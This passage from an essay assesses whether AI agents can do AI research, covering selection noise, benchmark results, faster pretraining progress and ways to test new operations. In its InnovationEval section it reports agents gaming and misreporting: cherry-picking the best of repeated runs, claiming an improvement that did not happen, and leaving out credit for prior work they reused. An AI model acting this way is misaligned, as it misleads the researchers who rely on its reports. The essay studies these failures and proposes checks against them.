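The most interesting result is that the agent twice found one attention head worked better than several in this network, and so used one. Multiple heads let a layer make several comparisons at once, which helps standard Transformers. An earlier published design for channel attention also uses a single head. Safdar and Saadeldin leave open whether the agent really rediscovered such findings or repeated patterns absorbed from its training text. They ran the experiment once, with one agent and no human researcher for comparison.

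### Telling real improvements from luck

Some of the agent's accepted changes raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.12 points. On 10,000 test images, that is 12 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Keeping every change that improves the score will therefore let in some useless ones.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) argues that this is the main reason self-improving agents stall. In tests of seven methods and six models, with over ten million calls to language models, the agents did propose helpful changes. But the selection step was no better than random at telling them from harmful ones, so errors built up from round to round. Two runs of the same method often differed by more than the few percentage points that separate published methods. Ren tested changes to prompts, skills and stored memories, not architectures, but an architecture search that scores each design once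 on a small test set has the same weakness. If Ren is right, such systems are limited more by something like Cao and Yang's verifier gap than by a shortage of new ideas.

An agent can also exploit the noise. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published results from InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

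Under a generous interpretation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement. Its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when running times were similar. Even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods the model already had access to. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve on the existing method, although it claimed it had.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better scores. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 20 identical runs will be, on average, about 0.9 points above the method's mean score. Transcripts show that both agents recognised that selecting scores this way would inflate their results. Their write-ups described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work those methods built on.

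Owen and Bye then looked at newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so implementing a known idea was also a bottleneck. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, and these scores describe only a few models on one task in 2026.

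A broader test supports the same conclusion. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 AI research tasks that Scale AI published in December. Agents are scored by how much of the gap they close between a working baseline and the best possible result. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4. On pre-training tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent. That figure may be too low, because the benchmark treats a loss of zero as the best possible result on some tasks, and no language model can reach zero on ordinary text, where the next word is often uncertain.

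Agents do worst when success is hard to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that agents now make progress on tasks with easily verified results, but concludes from two case studies that they cannot yet do open-ended research.

### Faster progress in 2026

Meanwhile, OpenAI's language models have begun to improve much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gives OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict held-out text, which here is the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, plots the 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the figures use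 natural logarithms, the probability the models give to each actual token now rises by about 17 per cent a year on average, compared with about 2 per cent before.

A falling loss does not by itself show that agents doing AI research caused it. More compute, better data, careful tuning, an old idea that finally works at scale, or a new operation devised by a person or an AI system could each produce the same curve.

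gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved those problems, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and used computing power that it had not been able to use before. The model that appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve, fits this story. gw does not claim to know that it is true, but considers it the explanation that others need to beat.

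Data may matter more than any of the four hand-chosen parts. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on selected pairings of model designs and training data from each year between 2019 and 2025. They estimated that improvements in data cut the computing needed to reach the same test scores by a factor of 12.0, while improvements in the model and training recipe, which include the architecture and the optimizer, cut it by a factor of 3.7. The experiment was small, and large models may behave differently. Still, a company could speed up its progress considerably by improving its data, without inventing a new operation.

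The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has a log of individual contributions that shows who devised what. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that people made the deep contributions it lists. One of them was Muon, which cut the record time by 21 per cent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, in October 2024. Four recent records are tagged as made with help from AI systems.

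The essay also describes an AI system that sped up low-level code used in the protein model AlphaFold by more than 15 per cent over the best human version. Expert engineers thought its strategy was similar to the best people's "but executed better". The system made an existing operation faster but did not add a new one.

### Do agents inherit their makers' vocabulary?

An agent that writes code can, in principle, express any architecture, as LISP could express any heuristic. Which ones it tries depends on its language model, which learned from published work. This probably explains both the agent's high hit rate and its preference for familiar designs. Lenat thought his program AM worked because LISP's designer had tied the language to mathematics. The research literature plays a similar role for a coding agent, and this may limit the agent most where the literature is thin.

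The experiments so far fit this account. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept returning to a small set of well-known papers and rarely used recent or little-cited ones. AgentNAS filled its slots with known kinds of module, and the best result in Epoch's test came from a model with prior knowledge of the answer. Li and colleagues' system kept rediscovering the Huber loss, which is probably another example.

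People also build new methods from existing operations. The Muon optimizer relies on the Newton–Schulz method, a numerical technique much older than deep learning. Any new operation written in code is a combination of existing ones, just as "multiply" is a combination of additions and loops. If reusing existing operations ruled out invention, hardly any human work in the field would count. A fairer test seems to be whether the combination was missing from the agent's training data and proved useful well beyond the task that prompted it.

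AutoML-Zero provides some evidence that a system can reach important ideas without reading about them. Its search used no text, yet it found programs that learn by backpropagation. However, people had chosen operations that make backpropagation short to write, so they influenced the result through that choice rather than through text.

A direct test would be to train a capable language model only on text from before a known invention. For example, the text could stop in early 2014, just before researchers added attention to recurrent translation networks. The experimenters would show the model that these networks do badly on long sentences and see whether it proposed anything like attention. Epoch's test is a small version of this, since it relied on a paper that appeared after the models' training data ended. The full experiment would be harder because there is much less old text, and a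 model trained on it might fail only because it is weaker.

For a new operation that an agent produces today, researchers could check several things:

- They could search the literature and the agent's own transcripts for earlier versions, since Epoch's transcripts revealed borrowing that the write-ups barely acknowledged.
- They could remove the operation and retrain, with several random seeds and at more than one size of network. This is the removal test that Cao and Yang recommend, with enough repetition to rule out luck.
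- They could try it on tasks that the agent never saw, because an operation that helps only on its original task is closer to tuning.

The last check takes time. In October 2024, the evidence for Muon was mostly a faster speedrun, and developers later began using it in production-scale language models. If an agent wrote an equally good operation in November 2026, it might look like another small record for now.
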